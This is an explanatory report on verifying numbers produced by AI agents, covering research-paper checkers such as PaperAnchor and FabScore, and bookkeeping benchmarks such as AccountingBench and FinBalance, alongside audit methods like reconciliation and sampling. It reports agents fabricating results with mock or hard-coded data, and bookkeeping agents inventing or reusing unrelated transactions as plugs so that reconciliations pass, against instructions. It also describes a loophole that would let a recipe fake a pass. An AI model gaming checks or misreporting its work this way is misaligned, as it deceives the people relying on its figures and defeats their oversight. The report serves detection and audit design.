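Sometimes the evidence is missing for an entire project. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to audit 188 repositories that research agents had produced, but could not check 92 of them. In 79, the data or the trained model was unavailable, 10 lacked source code and 3 had no report. They classed these repositories as unverifiable rather than inconsistent, and warned that their error rates apply only to the other 96.

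Agents could make tracing easier by recording the source of each number as they write. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that every claim in a report carry a link to its evidence and a note on whether the evidence supports it. If an agent claimed a gain of 4.2 percentage points and the log recorded a smaller gain, a reviewer could find the conflict by searching for claims marked as contradicted. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that this proposal only describes a checker, whereas they built and tested one that doesn't need such links. They recommend a simpler approach for agent developers, inserting values directly from the result files instead of retyping them.

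All measurements of the checker come from one benchmark, where the papers are in LaTeX and the results are in readable text files. The agents also knew beforehand that their numbers had to be traceable to the logs. Agents without that instruction might keep poorer records, and the ratio of misattributed to missing numbers could differ in bookkeeping or medicine.

Even a perfect trace shows only that a reported number matches a file the agent wrote. If a script generates random numbers and saves them under the label "test_accuracy", and the paper reports them correctly, the checker can certify them. Detecting such numbers requires the raw data and the code as well as the saved results.

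## Recomputing numbers from the raw data

Tracing can't catch a script that divided by the wrong sample size, because the log contains the same wrong result as the paper. A checker who recalculates the number from the raw data using the right sample size will notice the mistake.

Auditors have two procedures of this kind. OpenTuition's *What are the evidence gathering procedures identified in ISA 500 Audit Evidence?*, a study site's summary of the international standard, describes recalculation as checking mathematical accuracy and reperformance as independently carrying out a procedure or control. Suppose a company reports that its customers take 41 days to pay on average. To recalculate that figure, an auditor averages the company's list of payment times again. To reperform the work, she starts from the invoices and bank records and decides which invoices belong in the average. She may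 then discover that the company left out its slowest-paying customers, which she could not learn from averaging the same list again.

A program can check an AI agent's paper by rerunning a calculation the agent specified, or a second agent can work out the calculation for itself. Nguyen and Bagci tested both methods.

### How PaperAnchor checks a number

PaperAnchor requires a writing agent to attach a short program, called a recipe, to every number it adds or changes. If the agent writes that accuracy reaches 70.4% with 12 frames, the recipe opens the file of individual answers, selects those with 12 frames, and returns the unrounded percentage that are correct. The agent also adds one line describing what the recipe calculates.

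The checker runs the recipe and compares its result r with the printed value v. If v has d decimals, the two must satisfy

|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d).

The recipe must also read at least one data file from outside the paper's folder, and every file it reads must be unchanged since the system took a snapshot before the writing session. Prose notes don't count as data because they can be out of date. The recipe may not contain the printed value as a constant or call a rounding function.

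In Nguyen and Bagci's example of the method, the paper gives an accuracy of 84.8%, but the recipe returns 81.8421. The difference is almost 3 points, and the rule allows only 0.05, so a printed value of 81.8 would pass. The checker reports both values and prompts the agent to check that the recipe calculates what the sentence describes. If it does, the agent should correct the number and leave the recipe alone.

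Because the agent names the calculation, the checker doesn't have to search thousands of stored values for one that might fit. It also needs no AI model. On five of eight test papers, checking every number took less than a second, and the slowest took about 80 seconds.

"Raw data" here usually means the detailed results of a finished experiment, such as whether a model answered each question correctly. PaperAnchor doesn't repeat the experiment.

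### Errors in a sample of 300 numbers

To see what mistakes agents make on their own, Nguyen and Bagci had two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Sonnet 5.5, revise papers based on ten real repositories. The agents added or changed 1,192 numbers. The random sample of 300 on which value lookup did so badly came from these numbers.

Two AI auditors, Sonnet and the still larger Opus 5.5, labeled that sample from the raw data without seeing the recipes. They agreed that 13 numbers, about 4% of the sample, were wrong. They disagreed about 9 others, and at least one of them considered another 85 to be settings, conventions or not claims at all.

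The agents had calculated their new numbers instead of inventing them, and the mistakes were mostly small. One paper printed 15.1 where the data gave 15.04. Another reported a difference of 48 percentage points that was really 48 episodes out of 200, or 24 points.

| Method | Wrong numbers flagged (of 13) | Correct numbers flagged (of 193) | Share of these flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
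| Value lookup | 1 | 22 | 4% |
| Recomputation | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| Opus audit, low cutoff | 11 | 16 | 41% |
| Opus audit, 50% cutoff | 11 | 0 | 100% |

Recomputation caught nearly all the errors, but only one in three of the numbers it flagged was wrong. It flagged 12% of the correct numbers, and because there were about 15 correct numbers for every wrong one, these false alarms outnumbered the real errors.

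Eight of these false alarms came from recipes that calculated the wrong quantity and seven from recipes that read a prose note. The other nine, mostly missing tags or recipes that the agent had given up on, would matter less in practice. The agents wrote all these recipes after finishing their papers and had no chance to fix them. In a live session, the checker would report the problem, and the agent could add the tag or finish the recipe. If that removed all nine, 12 of the remaining 27 flags (44%) would be correct.

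AI models produced the labels, so a team member checked 122 of the numbers by recomputing them by hand. A second person independently recomputed 50 of these, and the two agreed on 47. The manual check found 16 errors, including 2 in numbers that both AI auditors had labeled correct. Recomputation had flagged 14 of the 16 errors, and value lookup had flagged 3.

### An audit agent that does its own calculations

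The Opus audit in the table is closer to reperformance. An Opus agent received the finished paper and the repository, worked out for itself how to calculate each number, and estimated the probability that the printed value was wrong. Nguyen and Bagci set the cutoff for flagging a number at a low 6% after seeing the results, so that the audit would flag no more correct numbers than recomputation did.

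The AI labels are biased toward this agent because one of the two labelers was the same model. According to the human recount, the audit caught 12 of the 16 errors at the low cutoff and 9 at the 50% cutoff, where it also raised 3 false alarms.

Among the numbers that people rechecked, recomputation had 27 false alarms and the low-cutoff audit had 10, but this comparison is unfair to recomputation. People rechecked all 24 numbers that recomputation had flagged and the AI auditors had called correct, but only 76 of the 169 that recomputation had passed, so many false alarms by other methods were never counted. For example, value lookup had 22 false alarms according to the AI labels but only 8 in the recheck.

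A strong audit agent is about as good as recomputation at finding errors, but it misses different ones. Opus skipped some numbers and let small rounding errors pass. Recomputation missed two numbers because the recipes were wrong. Together, the two methods caught all 16 errors but also raised 31 false alarms.

### Automatic and optional checks

Nguyen and Bagci also tested when a check should run. They planted 138 errors in 24 papers, three versions from each of eight repositories, with up to six errors per paper. Of these errors, 96 made the paper's own method look 6% to 13% better, and the rest slightly changed a number's last digit. A Sonnet agent then revised each paper in response to an LLM's review, under one of seven conditions.

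| Condition | Planted errors left per paper | Agent's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Optional tool | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Opus audit at the end | 0.12 | 14.0, plus 18.6 by the auditor |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of failing edits | 0 | 19.9 |
| Numbers filled in from recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

With no check, the agent corrected 61 of the planted errors while responding to the review. Giving it PaperAnchor as an optional tool made no significant difference, although the prompt explained the rules and the command to run. When the same check ran automatically, no planted errors remained.

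The random refusals tested whether an agent corrects more errors just because it has to look again. This condition rejected edits to numbers about as often as the real check did, with a general reminder to make sure the numbers followed from the data. The random refusals helped very little, so the agent evidently needed to know which number was wrong and what value the data gave.

Only 3 of the 138 errors remained after the final audit, but the difference from the automatic checks was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The audit also led the agent to change 14 numbers that their recipes supported. Thirteen of these were in one paper, where the auditor's choice of which models to count differed from the recipe's.

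The zeros in the table show that the agent corrects numbers when it gets a message that they are wrong, but not that PaperAnchor finds every error. Each planted error replaced a number that already had a working recipe, so the checker was almost certain to flag it. The 14 out of 16 from the random sample, where the agents' own recipes could be wrong, is the better estimate of its catch rate.

When the check was optional, the smaller model, Haiku, left 0.83 errors per paper and the larger model, Opus, left none, although Opus revised only eight papers. Both took more than 30 turns per paper, compared with about 7 for Sonnet. Nguyen and Bagci didn't record whether Haiku and Opus used the optional check or test them without it, so it is unclear whether it helped. With automatic messages, neither model left any errors.

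Requiring recipes also reduced the number of new numbers Sonnet added per paper from about 31 to between 10 and 13. Readers may prefer fewer numbers if a program can check them, but the agent may also have left out useful analyses.

An automatic check can fail without anyone noticing. In early runs, PaperAnchor did nothing if it exceeded its time limit, and it missed edits that the agent made through the command line. In both cases, the lack of a warning looked like a pass. Nguyen and Bagci added a log of every decision and recommend keeping it on.

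### Agents told to keep their results favorable

The agents in the main experiment had no reason to keep a false number, so Nguyen and Bagci repeated part of the experiment with a note in which the "lead author" told the agent not to weaken the headline results and to keep every number about the paper's own method at least as favorable as before. Correcting any of the 96 flattering errors meant disobeying the note.

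With automatic messages or refusals, the agent still corrected all 96. With the optional tool, it left 1.79 flattering errors per paper, almost the same as the 1.75 without the note. No agent changed a recipe to make a planted error pass.

This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one sentence in a prompt. Nguyen and Bagci point out that a model might be harder to correct if its training rewarded it for keeping a result. Such a model could also exploit weaknesses in the rules. The ban on constants covers only the printed value, so a recipe that opened a data file and returned 80 + 4.8 without using its contents would apparently pass.

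### Why a reviewer's score is no substitute

Many paper-writing agents revise their drafts until an LLM reviewer's score stops rising. If false numbers lowered the score enough, the reviewer could do some of the checker's work. Nguyen and Bagci tested this by changing five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that the new values contradicted the rest of the paper.

| Reviewer | Reviews that quoted a false number | Drop in score (out of 100) | Typical difference between two reviews of the unchanged paper |
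|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 91 of 98 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 92 of 100 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | 98 of 100 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Nearly every review quoted at least one of the false numbers, yet the scores barely changed. The count includes reviews that merely repeated a false number in their summary, so it doesn't show how many reviewers noticed the errors. But the scores would be a poor guide even if the reviewers had noticed every error. When Nguyen and Bagci deleted the experiments section and every table, Haiku's average score fell by only 0.1 points and Opus's by 6.3.

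The models did much better in an earlier test that gave them the original alongside the version with five false numbers. They chose the original 88% to 94% of the time. Someone reviewing an agent's work normally has no correct version to compare it with.

### Rerunning the experiment

PaperAnchor starts from saved results, so it can't be used to check whether the experiment was run as the paper describes. *FabScore*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a coding agent that extracts every numerical result and figure from a finished paper and looks for conflicts with the code, data and logs. If that is inconclusive, the agent runs the experiment. It labels each claim as verified, fabricated, or unverifiable because the code is missing or the evidence is insufficient. It divides fabrications into three kinds, according to whether the conflict is in the data, the experiment or the reported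 result.

FabScore's definition of fabrication includes invented numbers and ordinary programming mistakes that make an experiment differ from its description. Of 6,978 claims in 144 AI-written papers, FabScore verified 50%, could not verify 29%, and labeled 21% as fabricated. The fabrication rate ranged from 0.4% for FARS, a research system from 2026, to 54% for an agent from 2025.

FabScore's flags are very reliable when Claude Code does the checking. On 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that FabScore reported (99%). With OpenAI's Codex, they confirmed 270 of 337 (80%), so Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose Claude Code.

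They did not measure the catch rate, because finding every fabrication by hand would have taken too much work. But the comparison suggests that Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabrications, assuming the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way. In that case, there were at least 270 fabrications to find, and the overall rate of 21% would be too low.

Most of the evidence seems to have come from reading the files rather than running the code. An LLM sorted the 1,479 fabricated claims by cause, and only about 21 were counted as fabricated because a new run gave a different result. About 177 conflicted with stored logs or result files, and 588 involved mock data, simulated results or hard-coded values.

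AI reviewers raised concerns about only 14% of the fabrications that FabScore found in conference submissions. Nguyen and Bagci's reviewers had an easier task, because the false numbers contradicted other parts of the same paper. Reviewers who rely on a paper's text usually can't see that its code does something different from what the text describes.

### Linking numbers to their source

Other systems record where each number came from as the agent writes. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, which links each number in the results section to a table, then to an output file, and then to the lines of code that created the file. If the agent needs a number that the code didn't print, such as a value in another unit, it writes a formula, and the system calculates the result. Software checks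 that every number has a valid link, but a human reader still has to judge whether the code is right.

About 80% to 90% of data-to-paper's papers on simple research goals had no major errors, but 90% of those on the most complex goal failed. These 2024 rates are for the whole system and don't measure the effect of the links, which Ifargan and colleagues added only to later papers. In the ten papers where the system chose its own research question, every table correctly showed the results of the analysis, but two papers had serious errors in the analysis or its interpretation that links alone would not have prevented.

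*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a way to check numbers that an agent looks up instead of calculating. The database sends each value with an identifier, and the model puts that identifier next to the number it writes. The program that displays the answer compares the model's number with the database value and marks it as verified only if they match. The model can't fake this mark by writing a check mark in its text, because only the display program can add it.

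In Solatorio's example, the database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The written figure fails if the rule requires an exact match and passes if it allows rounding to two decimals. Solatorio's definition rounds both values before comparing them, so a rule that rounds too coarsely can accept wrong numbers. If it allowed rounding to whole numbers, a displayed 6.4% would count as verified against a true value of 5.7%, since both round to 6.

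Solatorio proves that a number gets the mark only if it matches a database record under the chosen rule. He reports no catch rate, and the method doesn't yet cover values that the model derives from several records, such as ratios. It also doesn't check whether the database is right.

*VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the links to an agent's conclusions. As the agent's code runs, the system records which data and earlier variables each new variable depends on. The agent attaches statements, such as "revenue grew by 12.3%", to variables and can derive further statements from them. A reader can trace any conclusion back through these steps to the original file.

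An LLM judged that VeriGraph's evidence supported 87.6% of the claims in its answers. The best ordinary agent in the comparison, running GPT-5.4, reached 78.5%. But well-supported claims don't guarantee a correct answer. A version of VeriGraph that skipped one stage of training reached 95% on this measure but scored only 6% on a benchmark of questions about tables.

### When the program calculates something else

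A recipe can be free of bugs and still calculate the wrong quantity. One paper in Nguyen and Bagci's sample reported 14 data series. The recipe counted 14 entries, so the number passed. But the paper's sentence was about distinct series, and there were only 12, because two of the entries were variants of other series. The human recount found two errors that recomputation had missed, and both were of this kind.

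PaperAnchor can miss misattributed numbers for the same reason. If an agent reports the baseline's fidelity as its new method's, and the recipe reads the baseline's results, the two values will match. The other systems' links have the same weakness. Proof-Carrying Numbers would verify the Philippines' growth rate in a sentence about Vietnam, because it compares only the values. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their system checks whether a statement is attached to an existing variable, not whether it describes that variable truthfully.

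The recipe can also mislead a second checker. In an earlier audit by Nguyen and Bagci, AI auditors who could read the recipes reported 40 errors. New auditors who could not see the recipes disagreed about 17 of them. In about 10 of these cases, the first auditor had trusted a recipe that calculated a slightly different quantity from the paper's and had wrongly called the paper's number an error.

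An auditor should therefore work out the calculation from the sentence before looking at the agent's program. Nguyen and Bagci suggest an option that takes less work, which is to have a model compare the sentence with the recipe's one-line description, but they did not test it. It would help only if the description is accurate, and an agent that mistakenly reports a count of distinct series in the sentence might make the same mistake in the description.

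### Data invented before the snapshot

PaperAnchor's snapshot prevents an agent from creating a data file during the writing session and then citing it as evidence. But the same agent may have run the experiments earlier. Suppose a download failed before the writing session and the agent filled the missing file with random numbers. The snapshot would include the invented file as raw data. A recipe could calculate the file's average correctly, and the paper's number would pass every rule. Nguyen and Bagci's repositories came with real results, so their experiments don't test this case.

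Rerunning the original code may not expose a fabricated number. One conference submission that FabScore examined reported a success rate of 85.5%, supposedly the share of attempts in which a system reached its goal. The evaluation script generated this figure by adding random variation to a preset base rate of 0.85. Another run would give a similar result, or exactly the same one if the script fixed the starting point of its random-number generator. FabScore caught the problem because the code did not measure what the paper described.

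Taking the snapshot before the experiments begin would protect data that the agent was given. A checker could then require every recipe to start from those original files, although this would often mean repeating long calculations. The snapshot would not protect data that the agent collects itself, such as downloads or measurements, because those files don't exist yet. The checker needs a separate copy of downloaded data from the archive, or a record of the measurements from the instrument.

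## Reconciliation when an agent keeps the books

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same thing and explaining every difference. Bookkeepers can usually check their books against an independent record, because the bank keeps its own list of every payment. Reconciliation works poorly if an agent keeps one of the records and can change it until the two agree.

### Double entry and the bank statement

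In double-entry bookkeeping, a company records every transaction in at least two accounts. When it pays $500 in rent, the bookkeeper adds $500 to the rent account (a debit) and takes $500 from the cash account (a credit). Total debits must equal total credits, so an amount entered on only one side shows up quickly. But the totals still agree if somebody leaves out a transaction, records one in the wrong account, or invents both sides of one.

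A bank reconciliation compares the cash account in the company's ledger with the bank statement. The bookkeeper adjusts the bank's balance for items the bank hasn't processed yet, and the ledger's balance for items that only the bank has recorded.

| | Bank | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on March 31 | $19,610 | $18,240 |
| Deposit not yet on the statement | +$400 | |
| Check not yet cashed | −$1,850 | |
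| Bank fee not yet in the ledger | | −$30 |
| Adjusted balance | $18,160 | $18,210 |

The ledger still shows $50 more than the bank. A bookkeeper who can't find the reason might record $50 of "miscellaneous expenses" and take it out of cash. This is a plug, an entry made only to remove a difference. Both balances would then be $18,160, and debits would still equal credits.

The $50 may be the net result of larger errors. Suppose the books omit both a $650 refund to one customer and a $600 payment from another for an old invoice. After the plug, the company's profit is $600 too high, and the books still show a debt that the second customer has already paid.

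People use plugs too. Companies often tolerate a plug of a few dollars because finding the error would cost more, but some plugs are much larger. The US government's audit office reported that one Defense Department accounting office made $1.03 billion of unsupported adjustments in 2010.

A legitimate correction can look much like a plug, which is an entry that makes records agree but has no document to support it. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that records an invoice for £37,480.16 as $49,601.24. By the time the company pays, the pound has risen and the bank deducts $51,422.78. The bookkeeper makes the two records agree by entering the extra $1,821.54 as an exchange loss, which is supported by an exchange-rate notice and a payment record.

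### A year of bookkeeping in AccountingBench

In July 2025 a team at Penrose, a New York company, published AccountingBench, which tested whether agents could keep the books for a year for a real software subscription company with millions of dollars in revenue. The data came from that company's payment, card, payroll and banking services, according to the team's announcement on the forum Hacker News. The agents could search these data and run code. They had to close the books every month, which means completing the month's entries and reconciling the accounts.

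Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's main results. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

The agents nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. Forum users on frontpage quoted Penrose's explanation that models had invented transactions or used unrelated ones to make the totals agree. One agent wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." Penrose had explicitly told the agents not to do this. According to a team member, the instruction helped at first, but the models eventually ignored it.

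An agent can easily find unrelated transactions that fill a gap. Suppose it can choose from 25 old receipts and payments of up to $1,000 each. It can combine them in 2^25, or about 33.5 million, ways, but their totals can take only about 2.5 million different values to the cent. On average, at least 13 combinations give the same total, so the agent can probably match a small gap exactly.

False entries also made the following months harder, because each month started from the previous month's balances. A team member described a bank account whose opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank's by more than $100,000. With such a gap, the models tended to do nothing or to enter transactions without removing duplicates, which made the balances worse.

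The scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best performers, Claude 4 and Grok 4, are several generations behind current models, the test covered a single company, and the published chart showed only the most accurate of three runs. But a better model could still use a plug to make the totals agree if it can write to the ledger and can't move on until they do.

### Replaying an agent's entries

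FinBalance tests whether a model's balance sheet, the list of what a company owns and owes, follows from the model's own entries. Tumpati and colleagues gave six models invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from fictional companies. The models had to write the entries, cite the documents behind each one, and report the final balance sheet.

Tumpati and colleagues scored the model's reported balance sheet against the correct one. They also had a program replay the model's entries, applying each in turn to the opening balances, and scored the result against the correct balance sheet. For example, if a company starts with $10,000 in cash and the model records a receipt of $3,000 and a payment of $1,200, the replay gives $11,800. A reported balance of $11,300 would not match the model's own entries.

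| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries written, as a share of the number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet 47% of the time, but it reported the correct balance sheet only 7% of the time. The models wrote their totals as text instead of having a program add up the entries. GPT-5 was the only model that ran with reasoning on, which may be why its two scores are almost equal.

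Ordinary accounting software avoids this problem by calculating the balance sheet from the entries. An auditor can also replay the entries without knowing the correct answer, but the replay can't show that the entries are right or that none are missing. More than half of GPT-5's balance sheets were wrong by either measure.

Telling a model about a mismatch can help it correct its balance sheet but also make it less likely to report contradictory documents. In a smaller test with 143 bundles, a program gave three models the difference between each section of their balance sheet and the replayed one, and let them revise it once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But some bundles contained contradictory documents, such as a tax-free invoice that relied on an expired exemption certificate. For these bundles, the model should have reported the contradiction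 instead of producing a balance sheet. After the feedback, the rate of correctly identifying the contradiction fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen and 13 for Gemini, though Gemini's drop could be chance.

Tumpati and colleagues think the feedback pushed the models toward making the figures agree when they should have questioned the documents. The agents in AccountingBench behaved similarly. This suggests an agent should be allowed to leave a difference unresolved. Accountants record such amounts in a suspense account, where an unexplained $50 stays visible until somebody finds the cause.

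### When both records are wrong

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 160 tasks, including 61 reconciliations, from ten simulated companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and about 14 grading criteria for each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliations. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none completely solved more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. Benchek and colleagues chose companies whose tasks earlier models had done badly on, so agents probably do better on everyday bookkeeping.

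One example shows how two matching records can both be wrong. A law firm pays some costs for its clients and recovers the money later, so it should record them as an asset, not an expense. The task was to reconcile the firm's list of these costs with the corresponding ledger account. Both showed a zero balance. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, reported that they agreed and that the ledger needed no adjustment.

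The firm had recorded $23,500 of these costs as ordinary expenses, so they were missing from both records. The model had found the bills but never opened the document that explained how to treat them. A bank reconciliation would not have caught the mistake either, because the same amount leaves the bank whichever account the firm records it in.

Finding a discrepancy doesn't guarantee that an agent will correct it. Mercor notes in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* that a model may identify a discrepancy early and then omit or contradict it in its final entry.

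Newer models score higher. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, each with a margin of error of almost 5 points. The benchmark now has 100 tasks instead of 160, so the improvement since July is hard to measure exactly. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that even the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

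AccountingBench, FinBalance and APEX-Accounting measure how well agents do bookkeeping, but not how often an independent reconciliation would catch an agent's false entries.

### Controls on an agent that keeps the books

The value of a match depends on what the agent can change and on how closely the checker compares the records.

| The agent can change | The checker compares | What a match shows |
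|---|---|---|
| Only the ledger | Totals | Little, because a plug can close any gap |
| Only the ledger | Every item | The ledger contains each bank transaction once, with the right amount |
| The ledger and the bank record | Totals or every item | Almost nothing |

Companies use separation of duties to limit what one person can change. The employee who records payments can't also approve them or reconcile the bank account, so hiding a theft usually takes two people. A company can restrict a bookkeeping agent in the same way. The agent can add entries but can't delete old ones, and it can't edit the reconciliation or its rules. A person or a different agent reconciles the accounts.

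A second agent is less independent than it seems, because models can make the same mistakes. In one of Benchek and colleagues' tasks, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a single new lease as the company's total. These models came from different developers, and two copies of one model would probably make the same errors even more often.

The checker should get the bank statement directly from the bank, through an account that the bookkeeping agent can't use. If the agent downloads the statement and saves it as a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet is another of the agent's files, and it may contain errors even if the agent is honest. Public Accountant reports that models converting bank statements to spreadsheets drop rows, swap digits and lose minus signs. Auditors can also ask the bank to confirm the balance.

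With a reliable statement, a program can pair each bank transaction with one ledger entry that has the same amount, a similar date and the same payee, using each entry only once. In the March example, this would leave the $650 refund and the $600 payment unmatched on the bank's side and the $50 of miscellaneous expenses unmatched in the ledger, which would expose the plug and both errors behind it. The program would also catch an old transaction that an agent had entered a second time, because the statement would show only one payment for the two entries.

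An agent could still explain a gap by inventing a check that nobody has cashed yet, so the checker should look for outstanding items on the next statement. If the $1,850 check is real, it should appear there in April. Combined payments are also difficult because a card processor may pay out a week of sales as one deposit, and an agent could choose unrelated sales that add up to it. To prevent this, the checker can check the agent's matches against the processor's own list of the sales in each deposit.

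Item-by-item matching covers only cash, and it doesn't show whether an entry is in the right account. In AccountingBench, Claude recorded a web-hosting bill as a software subscription when it should have counted as a direct cost of the product. The payment matched the bank's record, but the company's reported gross profit was too high. Other entries, such as a machine's yearly loss in value, involve no bank payment.

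When auditors review individual journal entries, they look for those made just before or after the end of a period, those in rarely used accounts, those with round amounts, and those without an explanation or a supporting document. An agent's log makes this review easier because it records the order of the agent's steps. A program can list every entry that the agent made after a failed reconciliation and that exactly closed the gap.

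That list would include the $50 plug, but it might also include the genuine exchange loss of $1,821.54, so a reviewer has to check the documents behind each entry. The agent's citations don't reliably identify these documents. In the smaller FinBalance test, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions to cite carefully reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points. A wrong citation is therefore weak evidence of a plug, and the reviewer may have to search the files for the right document before deciding that none exists.

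## Analytical review, sampling and outside confirmation

Some entries in a company's books, such as a machine's yearly loss in value, have no outside record to match. An auditor can still check them by estimating what the figure should be, a method called analytical review. If a machine cost $50,000 and should last ten years, it loses about $5,000 a year, so an entry of $9,000 needs an explanation. Analytical review can expose a false number in an AI agent's report even when all the agent's files agree with each other, as long as the estimate doesn't come from those files.

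### How auditors form an expectation

The international standard *ISA 520* and its American counterpart, PCAOB's *AS 2305*, describe much the same procedure. The auditor checks that her data are reliable and uses them to form an expectation of the recorded amount that is precise enough to reveal a serious misstatement. She also decides how large a difference she will accept, and investigates if the recorded amount differs from her expectation by more than that.

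Auditors can base the expectation on earlier years, budgets, industry figures or facts outside the accounts. One example in AS 2305 compares total salaries with the number of employees, which may reveal unauthorized payments that look normal individually.

Detailed expectations work better than broad ones. Suppose a company sells about $100,000 of goods a month, and somebody adds a false sale of $30,000 in December. The false sale adds 2.5% to the year's sales, which an auditor could easily mistake for ordinary growth, but it adds 30% to December's.

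If the auditor finds a large difference, she asks the managers about it, but she normally needs other evidence to support their answer. An agent's explanation of a gap in its own log also needs support from other evidence.

She should also form her expectation before seeing the reported figure. An article in the Journal of Accountancy cites research suggesting that unaudited balances can unduly influence what auditors expect. This is easy to prevent with an LLM checker by withholding the report until the checker has written down its estimate.

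### How often it catches misstatements

*The Auditor's Application of Analytical Procedures* (Swan, 2001) reviews surveys going back to 1982 in which auditors consistently claimed that the method gave the first sign of more than 40% of all errors. But this is a share of the errors they found, and nobody knows how many they missed, so it doesn't measure what share of all errors the method catches.

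Swan tested analytical review more directly by planting errors in simulated accounts. Some common forms of it often gave false signals, and he concluded that they can be cheap but ineffective. He also quotes earlier researchers who found that analytical review may be good at spotting errors but "does not reliably indicate the absence of errors".

The record on fraud looks worse. *Detecting Fraud with Analytical Procedures* (Veno, 2025) cites a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which external auditors were the first to detect only 3% of frauds by employees and managers, while 5% were discovered by accident. However, the 3% covers everything external auditors do, and someone inside the company may notice a fraud before they do.

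AS 2305 warns that analytical procedures alone are "not well suited to detecting fraud", because managers can adjust the accounts until the relationships look normal. An agent that invents results can likewise choose values in the expected range, so a large mismatch is more informative than a match, which supports the number only weakly.

### Twenty training runs in 1.3 hours

Suppose an agent reports that it trained a model 20 times on one processor, at about 20 minutes per run. Done one after another, those runs should take about 400 minutes. The log covers only 78 minutes, which is enough time for three complete runs.

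The checker first needs to set a tolerable difference. If "about 20 minutes" could mean 15 to 25 minutes, the total could be 5 to 8.3 hours. The total in the log is far below that range, so the checker should investigate.

The agent may still have done all the work. It could have trained several small models on the processor at the same time, in which case the start and end times in the log would overlap. It would have needed to train at least seven at once to finish 20 runs in 78 minutes. The log might also cover only the last of several sessions, or 20 minutes might have been the time limit, with most runs stopping early.

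Timing one run helps narrow this down. If it takes 4 minutes, 20 runs would take about 80 minutes, which fits the log, so the reported duration is wrong but the runs probably happened. If it takes 20 minutes and the logged runs don't overlap, the checker should ask where the other 17 results came from.

### Other expectations

A checker can estimate many other quantities from an agent's claims and compare them with the files, the bill or published work. The figures below are examples.

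| Claim in the report | What the checker expects | Possible innocent explanation for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The agent trained and saved a model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each | A file of about 14 gigabytes | The agent saved only the parameters it had changed |
| It ran a test of 10,000 questions three times | 30,000 stored answers | The program saved only the totals |
| It used 400 processor-hours at $2 an hour | A bill of about $800 | The provider gave a discount |
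| It scored 93% where published methods score 70% to 75% | A score near the published range | The method is a real advance |

Repeated results should also vary by a predictable amount. If a model answers a share p of n randomly chosen questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to improve a model with a baseline score of 47.3%. The agent first tested on 50 items, where the standard error was about 7 percentage points, so an apparent improvement to 52% was less than one standard error above the baseline. When the agent switched to all 541 items, the standard error fell to 2.1 points, and the results showed that its fine-tuned models were worse than the original.

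Results can also vary too little. Suppose an agent reports the same score, near 47%, on five separate random samples of 50 questions. Chance would produce five identical scores only about once in 14,000 attempts. But a checker should expect identical scores if the agent gave the same model the same 50 questions each time and the model's answers involved no randomness.

### Audit sampling

Some checks take too long to apply to every number. An auditor with 10,000 invoices examines a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest.

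How many items does she need to be 95% sure of finding at least one error if 5% of them are wrong? A randomly chosen item is correct with probability 0.95, so the chance that n items are all correct is 0.95^n. She needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

0.95^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

She therefore needs 59 items. For other error rates, she replaces 0.95 with the share of items that are correct.

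| Share of items that are wrong | Sample needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 14 |

The formula assumes a very large population. In a small one, each correct number the checker draws noticeably raises the share of wrong ones among the rest, so a smaller sample is enough. If 7 of the 147 numbers in an average benchmark paper are wrong (just under 5%), the checker needs to draw only 51.

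Finding no errors in a sample of 59 numbers doesn't show that the report has none. If 1% of the report's numbers were wrong, the sample would have only a 45% chance of including a wrong one. The calculation assumes that the checker recognizes every false number it examines. Recomputation caught 14 of 16 errors in the manual check of PaperAnchor. At that rate, a checker would need to examine 67 numbers instead of 59.

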